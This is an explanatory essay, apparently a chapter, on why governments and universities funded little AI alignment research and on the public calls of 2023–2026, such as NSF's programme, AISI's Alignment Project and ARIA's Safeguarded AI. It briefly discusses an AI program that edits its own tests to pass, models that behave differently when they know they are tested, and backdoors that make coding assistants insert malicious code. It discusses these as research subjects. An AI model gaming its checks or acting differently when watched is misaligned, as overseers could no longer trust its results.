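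The gap with industry is much larger for building models. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) examined 650 notable models and picked out the quarter that used the most computing for their time. Academic groups built about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% by the early 2020s. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies built 16 on their own and universities built one. Allen and Taufer report that industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024, and that the research organisation Epoch AI found none from academia.

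The gap was smaller for everyday research. Besiroglu and colleagues also looked at the hardware used in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. On average, teams with authors from industry used hardware five times as powerful as academic teams did, and about 30% of industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. That is a serious disadvantage for academics competing with companies at the same kind of research, but it would not prevent most experiments on existing models.

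Access to computing also varied among universities. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and found that large technology firms and the top 50 universities had increased their presence at AI conferences since deep learning took off in 2012. They attributed the difference between large firms and less prestigious universities to unequal access to computing, which they termed the "compute divide". Differences among universities matter less for alignment than for most subjects, because many academic alignment researchers worked at universities like Berkeley and Oxford.

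### Processors, weights and engineers

A shortage of processors is the problem that a larger grant would fix most directly. After overheads, another $500,000 would buy the professor about 108,000 more hours of processor time, nearly quadrupling her supply.

No grant could buy the weights of a model whose owner kept them secret. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies sell access to frontier models that lets customers send text and receive answers, but not see the computations in between. A researcher could use such a service to count how often a model edits its tests, but not to trace which internal features led it to do so, or to change those features and see whether the behaviour stopped. For that she would need a company's cooperation, a job there, or an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights.

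This shortage began fairly suddenly. In November 2019 anyone could download the full version of GPT-2, then one of the most capable language models, and run it on a single GPU. Six months later OpenAI described GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger, and kept its weights private. Open-weight models of a similar size followed within a few years, but the leading companies generally kept their best models closed.

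Larger grants would only partly have met the need for engineers. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of GPU memory, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, so researchers have to divide it among many processors and make their experiment work across all of them. Besiroglu and colleagues add that large training runs often need dedicated engineers to deal with hardware failures, while one person or a small team does much doctoral research. If an experienced engineer costs $200,000 a year with benefits, three years with overheads come to $930,000, more than the professor's grant. A grant for a large centre could pay for an engineer shared by several groups, but the university would still have to offer a salary and career that could compete with a technology company's. FHI's trouble spending Open Philanthropy's money shows that a university may be unable to hire even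 when a donor will pay.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried to show that inadequate infrastructure was holding research back even when model weights were public. They took 184 papers from a survey of interpretability research and recorded the score of the largest open-weight model in each on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40%, although much better open-weight models had been released. Researchers may have chosen small models partly because they are easier to analyze. The survey can't distinguish that preference from a lack of resources, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues were introducing a service meant to provide those resources.

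### Experiments that needed little computing

Much alignment research needs little or no computing power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's theoretical work was mostly mathematics. Research on inferring people's preferences from imperfect choices, which the Future of Life Institute funded in 2015, could start with simple models of behaviour. OpenAI's "circuits" researchers developed their methods on image-recognition networks. The professor with the green doors planned to train small programs in simulated buildings. The Future of Life Institute's awards averaged about $190,000, so it evidently believed researchers could do useful work without buying a computing cluster.

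American academics could also apply for free time on national supercomputers. Researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on these machines between 2014 and 2023, according to Allen and Taufer. This concentration probably favoured the universities where alignment researchers worked. But the machines served every science and were not always well suited to deep learning, so free time on them could not replace a company's cluster.

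Another weakness of the computing explanation is that the same small grants supported the rest of academic AI. NSF made thousands of AI grants between 2017 and 2022, including some for robustness and interpretability, where researchers paid the same prices for processors. Small grants limited which alignment experiments academics could do, but they can't explain why so few grants went to alignment at all. They explain even less about DARPA, whose Explainable AI programme had $18.8 million for about a dozen teams in fiscal year 2019.

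Limited computing and closed weights help to explain the gap from about 2020 to 2022, when they also gave researchers a reason to join a company instead of applying for a grant. They explain little about the years before. Alignment research arguably depends on frontier models more than other subjects do. A small model may be unable to recognise that it is being tested, for instance, so researchers can't use it to study what a model does with that knowledge. But before 2020, even companies had no models capable enough for such an experiment, so no grant could have made it possible.

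### Public computing programmes

Governments have since begun to supply computing directly. Besiroglu and colleagues recommended that such schemes favour research that companies are likely to neglect, including interpretability and safety. The American scheme began with similar priorities. NSF launched the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024, and the pilot's first call was for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Reviewers rated about 50 proposals positively, but the pilot had resources for only 35.

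The call defined its subject so loosely that the 35 projects included work on permafrost, aquatic science, medical imaging and crop pests, as well as the safety and security of language models (San Diego Supercomputer Center, 2024). The pilot then grew well beyond its original theme, and NSF says it had supported more than 800 projects by September 2026. NSF also set up a permanent operations centre with $35 million over five years.

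NSF does not appear to have published the share of NAIRR computing that went to safety. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* highlights five projects. One is security research, much like IARPA's TrojAI, on whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. Another, the National Deep Inference Fabric, is more useful for alignment.

NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build the Fabric, which lets researchers study the internals of large open-weight models without having to host the models. A researcher writes an experiment on her own computer, specifying which values inside the model to read and which to change. The software sends these instructions to a server where the model is already running. The server carries them out alongside other people's requests and returns only the results she asked for. In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues raise the activity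 of three neurons in a model with 8 billion parameters, which makes it write "lie" where it would have written "truth".

The National Deep Inference Fabric offers models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. Running that model for 100 days would use the professor's whole computing budget. Sharing it spares each group most of the cost and engineering, though the Fabric can't provide access to the weights of closed models. The $9 million is the clearest public spending on computing for interpretability, but the Fabric's users don't have to work on alignment.

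Britain put more money into hardware. UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* announced two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at Bristol and Dawn at Cambridge. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, said Dawn would help make Britain a world leader in AI safety. The £300 million was more than eight times the yearly sum *Future Proof* requested in 2021 for a computing pool partly devoted to safety and alignment. The government has since promised another £1 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030.

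Researchers can apply for time by several routes. The values in this table assume $3 an hour, although the two machines use different processors.

| Route | GPU-hours per project | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for first-time users and tests | Up to 10,000 over three months | Up to $30,000 |
| UKRI call for novel research and early products | 50,000 to 150,000 over six months | $150,000 to $450,000 |
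| AI for science | 200,000 to 1 million | $600,000 to $3 million |

Even the smallest award in the UKRI call was larger than the 38,000 hours in the professor's three-year budget. The call had 2 million hours, enough for between 13 and 40 projects. Alignment researchers could apply, but UKRI particularly wanted projects that served the government's five missions, such as economic growth, the health service and clean energy. The larger awards were for the government's priority areas in science. As with NAIRR, there seems to be no published figure for the share that went to safety research.

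The UKRI call and the Gateway route provide no money, so they suit groups that already have staff. Two later programmes, the Alignment Project and AI Forge, offer both grants and computing resources.

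## What set off the first dedicated calls in 2023

On 27 February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, NSF published its dedicated call on safe learning-enabled systems. Eight weeks later, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on large general models like the one behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT probably prompted the British decision, but NSF had been negotiating its call for about a year, since before ChatGPT's release.

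### The terms of NSF's call

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million, half in fiscal year 2023 and half in 2024. Researchers could request up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four years if they promised experiments on an actual system. After each of the two deadlines, 26 May 2023 and 16 January 2024, NSF planned to make up to five of the smaller awards and four of the larger ones, which would total $10 million at full size. American universities and research nonprofits could apply, but companies could not.

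NSF ran the programme with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Open Philanthropy records a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme. If that was part of the $20 million, as seems likely, NSF itself paid about $7.5 million a year, or less than 1% of its spending on AI research. McAleese's estimate that academic funding rose to $11 million in 2023 includes the call's full $10 million for that year, so about $2.5 million of the increase was probably private money passed through NSF.

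NSF managed the reviews and chose the winners. The donors could observe the process and read anonymous reviews, panel summaries and the grant holders' reports, but they had no vote. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators. The donors therefore had their best chance to influence the research while NSF was still deciding what proposals to ask for.

### What NSF meant by safety

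NSF's introduction to the call listed failures that developers must prevent, including crashes, wrong predictions, too much confidence on unfamiliar data, and systems "competently achieving unintended objectives". Alignment researchers could describe the program that edits its tests in the same way. The phrase was more than a passing remark, because NSF used it again when it invited applicants to a webinar.

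NSF also wrote that safety may sometimes require new ways to reverse-engineer a trained model, find behaviour that external testing would miss, and change the model's internal logic directly. Work like OpenAI's "circuits" research would have qualified. Large general models were also eligible, although NSF described them only as "foundational learning-based systems" that people may later apply in many fields.

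The more practical parts of the call leaned towards reliability. NSF's open-ended list of safety notions included robustness, reliability amid uncertainty, resilience to rare extreme events, safe behaviour in new settings and reliability when people make mistakes. It did not include unintended objectives.

NSF excluded research on protecting systems against attackers, which other agencies counted as AI safety. This ruled out much of what DARPA and IARPA had paid for, including the search for hidden triggers. The boundary was hard to maintain. At a February 2025 meeting of grant holders and other researchers, one of the four working groups discussed attacks on language models and AI agents, according to the meeting's report, *Science of Safe AI*.

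Applicants also could not count safety gains that came only from better performance on standard measures. A team that made a car's camera more accurate on ordinary pictures would not qualify, even if the car then crashed less often. This rule made it harder to relabel ordinary machine learning as safety research, but it did not exclude all research that makes AI more capable. A tool for understanding models could qualify even if developers mainly used it to build stronger models.

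The most demanding rule required every applicant to state precisely what "safe" meant for the whole system and under which assumptions it would be safe. NSF would return a proposal unread if it lacked any of four labelled sections on the system's components, the rationale, the safety plan and its validation.

Alignment research was within the scope of NSF's call, but the application suited engineers of physical machines much better. Suppose someone had applied to study the program that edits its tests. She could promise that, on coding tasks drawn from a stated collection, the program would tamper with its tests in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. NSF accepted empirical evidence as well as mathematical proof, so 3,000 clean attempts on fresh tasks might have satisfied the reviewers. But she would also have had to assume that the program behaves the same way when nobody is checking, which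 alignment researchers doubt. An engineer working on a delivery vehicle makes assumptions about fog and braking distances, which she can measure.

### The first eleven projects

Later in 2023, NSF announced the first 11 projects, worth $10.9 million in total. Its one-paragraph summaries give enough detail to sort the projects roughly by subject.

| Main subject | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
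| Robots, vehicles and other autonomous machines | 6 | A supervisor that intervenes when a self-driving car or home robot acts unsafely (Princeton); stress tests for driving software (Virginia) |
| Generative AI | 2 | Theoretical assurances for systems like ChatGPT (Harvard); safety constraints on systems that generate sequences (UCLA and Illinois) |
| Power systems | 1 | Safe control during rare events (Virginia Tech and Berkeley) |
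| Reinforcement learning in general | 1 | Safety guarantees for systems that learn from rewards (Michigan, Arizona State and Ohio State) |
| Detecting unfamiliar data | 1 | Algorithms that notice when inputs differ from the training data (Wisconsin) |

Another reader might classify one or two projects differently. For example, one of the six in the first row, at the University of Pennsylvania, is also a reinforcement learning project. But no reasonable classification would make generative AI or alignment the main subject of the round.

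The Pennsylvania project is an example of a successful proposal. According to the ASSET Center's *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, the researchers want a robot to cook pasta and set a table without accidents. They plan to write each task in a logical language that specifies the order of the steps and what the robot must avoid. No formula exists for "don't spill the water", so they will show the robot visual examples of spilling and not spilling. The robot will estimate its own uncertainty and check its work as it goes. The researchers will then create situations in which it is likely to fail, first in simulation and finally in a mock kitchen.

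This goes further than the distance rule for a delivery vehicle, because the researchers can communicate a requirement they can't write down. It also has the problem the drones had with orange squares. If every example of a spill happens to show a wet floor, the robot may learn to avoid wet floors but still pour boiling water over the hob.

Other winners stayed closer to conventional engineering. Augusta University's *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems* describes a joint project with the University of Nebraska to assess whether an autonomous system will avoid hazards such as collisions with cars, bicycles and pedestrians. This work is useful, but everybody already agrees that such systems should avoid these collisions.

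The two generative projects came closest to alignment. The Harvard researchers wanted assurances that AI systems would behave as intended in both the near and the long term. The team from UCLA and Illinois had several aims, including aligning AI systems with human values and preventing bias. Even these grants probably paid for a mixture of subjects. Hanlin Zhang of Harvard later told other grant holders why strong watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or pictures as AI-generated, are impossible. This result matters for catching people who misuse AI but has little to do with an AI system's goals.

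### The second round

NSF's second round is harder to reconstruct because the best evidence is scattered among individual award records and university announcements. CPS-VO's *Whitebox Testing, Debugging, and Repairing for Multi-module Autonomous Vehicles* reproduces the record of one award, which runs from October 2024 to September 2027. The researchers will search for traffic scenarios that make a self-driving vehicle crash, work out which part of its software was at fault, and repair that part.

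A second record, CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, describes a project based on control theory and formal methods. Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* puts the university's part at $400,000. The project's abstract repeats whole sentences of NSF's call almost word for word, so abstracts like this are a poor guide to how much the call changed what researchers do.

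Another award, of $800,000, went to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang of the University of Illinois to measure and reduce unsafe output from language models automatically, since human raters are slow and often disagree (Adams, 2024, *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*). They want a model to recognise unfamiliar situations, give consistent answers in similar contexts, and respond in line with its user's objectives, particularly by not giving false or misleading information. They call the last of these "Alignment Safety". They plan to retrain open models and to improve closed ones through repeated prompting. Their examples of unsafe output are wrong diagnoses and garbled news stories, so they mostly mean errors in current products, but a method for detecting misleading answers could also be useful against a model that misleads people systematically.

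The fullest source is the agenda for the ASSET Center's February 2025 *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI*, which lists 21 short talks by grant holders. Twelve of the speakers match first-round projects, so the other nine probably won grants in the second round. Three of those nine spoke about vehicles or groups of interacting machines. Three spoke on subjects closer to value learning: Daniel Brown on guarantees for learned rewards, Momotaz Begum on learning safe behaviour from human demonstrations, and Sandhya Saisubramanian on aligning an AI agent's norms with people's. The others were Zhao, a speaker on networks that process graphs, and one on the long-term safety of people and AI systems that influence each other.

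Judging by the talk titles, the second round was somewhat closer to alignment than the first. But titles are weak evidence, and chance could easily produce such a difference between two groups of about ten projects. Researchers had until January 2024 to apply, so they could have been responding to a year of public alarm about AI. However, only one of the nine talks clearly came from a project on language models, and robotics researchers had been working for many years on learning people's preferences from their behaviour.

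Sorting projects by the machine they are about also misses some useful research. Deep-REAL's *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle* describes a University of Delaware project on self-driving cars, probably also from the second round. A count by title would class it as car research, but its publications include a method for training image models to give correct answers for correct reasons. That overlaps with alignment, since a system that is right for the wrong reasons in training may go wrong elsewhere.

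NSF has since archived the call, and its programme page, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, names no successor.

### Why NSF acted when it did

The person who announced the call on LessWrong wrote that it followed a year of negotiation, so the talks would have begun around February 2022. "A year" may be approximate, but ChatGPT came out only 89 days before the call, so it could have prompted the talks only if they took less than a quarter of the time claimed.

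| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About February 2022 | Talks on the NSF call begin |
| 22–23 September 2022 | NSF officials and researchers meet to discuss safety and trust in AI |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 27 February 2023 | NSF publishes its call |
| 13 March 2023 | The UK government promises a taskforce on foundation models |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter asks AI companies to pause the training of larger models |
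| 24 April 2023 | The UK government announces £100 million for the taskforce |
| 26 May 2023 | First deadline for the NSF call |
| 30 May 2023 | AI researchers and executives sign a statement on the risk of extinction |
| 7 June 2023 | The UK government announces a summit on AI safety |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Governments meet at Bletchley Park; the UK launches AISI |

The timing suggests that private money and repeated requests for a call set off the first dedicated funding. The LessWrong announcement thanked Open Philanthropy for support it called essential. That judgement came from someone who had wanted the call and was thanking a donor, but other evidence supports it. NSF had already worked with a private partner, Amazon, on Fairness in AI. In 2022 alignment researchers also tried to interest NSF through its Convergence Accelerator, but without a donor's money, and the attempt produced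 workshops but no research programme. These are only two cases, and the Convergence Accelerator suited alignment badly for other reasons, but private cash for a quarter of the cost presumably helped make the case inside NSF.

Five million dollars was less than 1% of what NSF spent on AI research in a single year, so the agency hardly needed the money. The offer was probably more valuable as a sign that someone outside the agency cared enough to pay, and as a reason for officials to spend time on this call instead of another.

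The donors' money also doesn't explain why the call came in 2023. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the Future of Life Institute's competition in 2015 and could have approached NSF at any time after that. By early 2022, Open Philanthropy had a larger budget, language models had improved a great deal, and a few researchers were looking for ways into NSF. Any of these changes could explain the timing. Nobody involved seems to have published an account of who first approached whom.

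Some of the initiative came from inside NSF. CPS-VO's *2022 NSF SafeTAI Workshop* gives the programme of an online meeting in September 2022 on safety and trust in AI, "particularly through formal methods/verification and theory lenses". Pavithra Prabhakar, an NSF official, presented the workshop's goals, and five months later she was one of the four programme directors named as contacts for the call. The workshop's programme does not mention a planned call, so the link between the workshop and the call is a guess, though a reasonable one. But the programme does show that at least one of these officials was already interested, before ChatGPT, in the kind of AI safety that people can specify and verify.

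This would explain why the call seems to combine two research traditions. Unintended objectives and the reverse-engineering of models are typical concerns of alignment researchers, while precise specifications are typical of formal methods. The winners came mostly from the second tradition. *Science of Safe AI* reports that most of them had backgrounds in control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled physical systems, and names the safety of autonomous systems as the programme's catalyst. Researchers from those fields played a large part in the meeting that led to the report, so they may have overstated their own subject's importance, but they had no obvious reason to leave out ChatGPT if NSF officials had told them it was the cause.

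ChatGPT may still have helped the call through its last stages of approval, and it changed how people talked about the programme afterwards. NSF announced the first awards as research on "autonomous and generative AI technologies", although its description of the call's scope had not mentioned generative AI. The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab, which studies robotics, announced its grants in two articles, including one on control in unfamiliar environments. Both articles begin with the release of ChatGPT before turning to robots or control systems.

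Michael Littman, who directed one of the NSF divisions behind the call, told Federal News Network that the agency was trying to "respond to the moment" now that ChatGPT and similar systems had drawn the public's interest. He was speaking about NSF's AI programmes in general, after NSF had received proposals for the safety call. He compared that call to the work of engineers who make bridges and aeroplanes safe, and asked how software could stay safe while it kept learning.

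### Britain builds a team

British ministers first promised a taskforce on foundation models, their term for large general models, in the *Integrated Review Refresh*, a statement of foreign and security policy published on 13 March 2023. The taskforce was then meant mainly to build national capability. When the government gave it £100 million in April, it still planned to spend the money largely on computing infrastructure and AI for public services. The government also wanted Britain to set an international example on safety, but a reader of the April announcement could easily have expected a programme to help hospitals and government offices use language models.

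No public record like that of NSF's year of negotiation shows that the UK decided on its taskforce before ChatGPT's release. The UK's 2021 National AI Strategy had mentioned the risk of non-aligned general AI but set no budget for addressing it. The public success of an American company's language model gave ministers an economic reason to spend quickly, and safety became the taskforce's main purpose over the following months.

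The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and the statement after the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. On 7 June he announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. Within two weeks the government had appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. In April Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race towards what he called "God-like AI". By September his team was called the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its advisers included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

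Hogarth's team hired researchers directly and signed contracts with outside groups, including ARC Evals (now METR), an American nonprofit that tested models for dangerous abilities. Such a group would have had to compete with professors for an NSF grant and, being foreign, could not have applied to EPSRC. A minister who wanted results before a summit in November also had no time for a research council's procedure.

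A government team could also get a kind of access to AI models that no university could buy with a grant. In June Sunak said that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had agreed to give Britain early or priority access to their models for research and safety. Ministers could ask for this because they had the power to regulate the companies.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The British government turned the taskforce into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (AISI), with Hogarth as its chair. AISI's first job was to test advanced models. It was also meant to do basic safety research and share information with other governments.

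In seven months Britain had gone from a fund for national capability to a state laboratory for AI safety. The laboratory dealt with some of the old obstacles to public funding better than grants would have, especially the lack of access to models. It did much less for university researchers who had ideas and needed money to pay students, and in 2023 Britain still had no dedicated call for alignment research.

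The research councils moved much more slowly than ministers. UKRI funded Responsible AI UK in the month Hogarth was appointed, but it had presumably planned that programme well before the spring and could not easily have redesigned a competition that was almost over. This is one reason why, when the political mood suddenly changed, ministers could create a new team sooner than existing funders could change what they paid for.

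### What the open letters changed

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the first of that year's two prominent letters on AI. Its signatories asked companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They also asked for "robust public funding for technical AI safety research", and the letter became one of the most widely read requests for such funding. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised the second letter, which appeared on 30 May and was signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its single sentence put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war but did not mention research funding.

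NSF published its call before either letter appeared, so neither can have caused it. The first letter came two months before the first deadline and might have encouraged a few more people to apply, but the second came four days after that deadline. Reviewers judged the first proposals during or after the most intense public discussion of AI risk up to that time, yet most of the winning projects were about robots, vehicles and other machines. Public attention may have made reviewers friendlier to alignment, but they could choose only from the proposals submitted.

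In Britain, too, the promise of a taskforce came nine days before the first letter. The letters may have had more influence on what the taskforce became. Sunak responded publicly to the statement on extinction, saying the government was looking at the issue very carefully, and announced the summit eight days after the statement appeared. But existential threats had come up at his meeting with the companies six days before the statement, so the statement did not introduce him to the idea, and officials had probably been working on the summit for longer than eight days.

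People and events other than the signatories may also have changed ministers' minds. GPT-4 had come out in March. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers. Company executives were meeting ministers in private, and British researchers had been warning officials for years. These possible influences overlapped in the same few months, so the order of events doesn't show which of them changed ministers' minds.

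The European Commission offers a rough comparison. Its officials read the same letters and could use the same chatbots, but it did not open its call on assessing general-purpose AI until 2025. The Commission plans its research programmes years in advance and was busy negotiating the AI Act in 2023, so its officials may have been just as worried. The delay suggests that public alarm alone was not enough to open a call. NSF also had a donor and interested officials already at work, and Britain had a prime minister who could set up a team outside the normal system.

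No published record shows that the letters changed the taskforce's purpose, that Hogarth's essay got him the job, or that NSF would have refused to open its call without Open Philanthropy's $5 million, though all three claims are popular. Internal papers could test some of them. The British government's business case for the £100 million would show what ministers thought they were paying for in April, before safety became the main purpose. NSF's drafts of its call would be even more useful. If a draft from the summer of 2022 already contained the phrase about unintended objectives, ChatGPT could not have been the reason for including it.

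## Who applied and what was funded once governments asked

In 2022 the forum member Larks argued that good applicants for AI safety money were scarce, and that a call from NSF would mostly attract academics who relabelled existing work. If he was right, earlier public calls would have achieved little. Governments have since opened enough calls to test part of his argument, and two British calls alone drew more than 1,100 applications. How much we can infer from this about earlier years depends on who applied and what they wanted to study.

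### The Systemic AI Safety Grants

AISI's first large grant programme focused on "systemic AI safety" rather than alignment. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, announced the programme, worth up to £8.5 million, at a summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* describes systemic AI safety as the study of how institutions and infrastructure can adapt to AI. One suggested project was to limit the spread of fake images by changing the platforms that carry them instead of the models that make them. According to UK AISI's *Systemic AI safety fast grants*, AISI had so far concentrated on the models but thought the risks also depended on the systems around them. Shahar Avin joined AISI on secondment from CSER, one of Cambridge's charity-funded centres, to lead the programme.

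UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that over 300 applications arrived from universities, businesses and nonprofits. AISI relied on the research council EPSRC and on Innovate UK, which funds business research, to run the evaluation. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel judged those on merit and potential impact, and AISI chose 20. Fewer than 7% of applicants succeeded, compared with 28% at NSF in 2020.

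Each project received up to £200,000, so the 20 together cost at most £4 million, less than half of the announced budget. *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from the Cambridge data science centre C2D3, says that AISI had planned larger awards in later rounds. AISI may have kept the rest of the budget for those.

Judging by their titles, about five of the 20 projects are about how AI agents behave. The closest to alignment is probably Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang's work at Oxford on hard choices. Chang, a philosopher, argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either. A machine that gives every option a numerical score can't represent this, and may confidently pick one when a person would want to be asked. Most of the other projects are about particular settings or groups, such as courts, hospitals, union members and people near someone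 wearing smart glasses. The 300 applications therefore show strong demand for safety money in a broad sense, but are weak evidence of how many people wanted to work on alignment.

AISI has also run a Challenge Fund for research in its priority areas. Universities, research bodies and nonprofits can apply for grants of £50,000 to £200,000, according to UK AISI's *AISI Challenge Fund*. AISI doesn't seem to have published how many applied.

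### The Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025, AISI opened the Alignment Project, a call devoted to alignment, with over £15 million from a coalition that included UKRI, Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several private funders. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares this sum, about $20 million, with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. Transformer, a news site on AI, gets most of its funding from Open Philanthropy.

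The rules removed several of the obstacles that had kept safety researchers away from public grants. UK AISI's *How to apply* invited universities, start-ups, nonprofits and independent teams anywhere in the world. Applicants could request money, computing credits or both, and AISI judged them on five criteria:

- relevance to alignment
- feasibility
- novelty
- practical use of the results
- the team's ability to deliver

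Applicants first sent a short expression of interest. AISI then assigned each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", who spent four weeks helping it write the full proposal. Applicants who had never written a grant proposal could therefore get help from someone who knew both the subject and the funder. A panel that excluded the sponsors made the final assessment. AISI normally paid monthly in arrears and only after progress reports, which still favoured established institutions over small groups with no savings to pay salaries from.

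The planned timetable was also fast. Applicants had six weeks to respond, and AISI planned to announce the shortlist one week later. It aimed to make decisions between 5 and 19 November, eight to ten weeks after the first deadline, compared with NSF's target of six months. AISI may not have kept to this plan. The awards were public by 6 March 2026, when *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reported them. Winners may have heard privately long before then, but if they did not, the process took almost as long as NSF's target.

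UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60. By then, OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government and others had joined the coalition, raising the fund to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, nearly half of the increase. As with NSF's 2023 call, a government ran the call, but companies and donors provided a good part of the money.

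Institutions submitted fewer than two applications each on average, so interest was not confined to a few well-known alignment groups. Many applications may still have been weak or barely relevant, and by 2025 language models had made it easier to write a plausible one. The shortlist is a better measure of how many applicants were good, but AISI presumably kept it short because it had money for only about 60 projects. The safer conclusion is that at least 60 teams, and probably over 100, had proposals that alignment specialists thought worth funding.

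### Three of the sixty projects

AISI described three projects to show the portfolio's range. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers train the checker to have as few aims of its own as possible, because aims might give it a reason to deceive. The system also tracks the source of each claim, which should help it separate facts from opinions it has read online.

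The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information shape people's behaviour. They and their colleagues are modelling how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time. They also want to know what it should remember. Developers can influence an AI system's behaviour by making it forget a conversation, which no employer has ever been able to do with an employee.

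Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Many settings of the weights can fit the training data well, and developers can't easily predict which one an ordinary optimiser will reach. In the example of the green doors, a program that has learned to find the exit and one that has learned to find the door would get the same score in training. Silverstein's optimiser is designed to reach each possible solution with a known probability. If it works at scale, researchers might be able to estimate how likely training is to produce the wrong program, and perhaps change the odds.

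Only the last of these projects resembles mainstream machine learning research. AISI also funded work in mathematics, learning theory and cognitive science. A call for proposals can evidently attract people who don't usually write about alignment, which supports Dori-Hacohen's side of the 2022 debate more than Larks's.

### A second round that did not follow

When AISI announced the awards, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, the programme's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, said that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. The website gave no reason for the change.

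The change matters because a single round favours people who already have a project in mind. A professor who first heard of alignment from the 2025 call had six weeks to prepare. She might have had a good idea by the following summer, but no call was open then. Universities are also unlikely to hire staff in a new field because of one call. The 41 shortlisted teams that AISI turned down presumably had nearly complete proposals, and a second round could have used those proposals at little extra cost.

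### ARIA's attempt to prove that AI is safe

Much like DARPA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) spends public money through directors who design their own programmes. One director, David Dalrymple, started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's budget is £59 million, more than twice that of the Alignment Project.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, begins with a weakness of testing. Testers can try only a limited number of prompts on a model, and users will later try others, so a good result gives little confidence about what has not come up. He wanted a guarantee for every plausible situation:

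for every C in I: probability of an unsafe outcome ≤ p

Here C is a set of conditions in which someone might deploy the system, I contains all the conditions experts consider plausible, and p is the highest risk they will accept.

Suppose a company wants an AI system to balance an electricity grid. Engineers, with help from AI models, first write a mathematical model of the power lines, the weather and electricity demand. Then they define harm. Dalrymple's sample definition counts only harm that would not have happened if the AI had done nothing, and requires its probability to stay below one in 10,000. For the grid, the rule might cover any hospital that loses power because of the AI system's decisions. Developers then train the AI system in a form that is easy to verify, and a second AI searches for a proof that the first meets the rule. A small, simple program checks the proof and would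 reject a false one, so nobody has to trust the AI that found it. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper", since the company may use the system only if the proof passes.

This does not require anyone to know the system's goals. A system that cut off hospitals would fail the check whether it did so on purpose or by mistake. But the proof is about the mathematical model, so it has the same weakness as the camera in the distance rule. If the engineers forgot that two hospitals share a substation, the hospitals could lose power even if the proof was correct. Dalrymple's answer was to have human experts audit the models and to have developers start in narrow fields such as grids, supply chains and clinical trials. That is reasonable for a grid, but nobody has yet written such a model for a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

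Dalrymple's larger aim was to convince governments and companies that they could limit advanced AI to use behind such gatekeepers, obtain more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime, and make the world safe enough for more powerful systems within 15 years.

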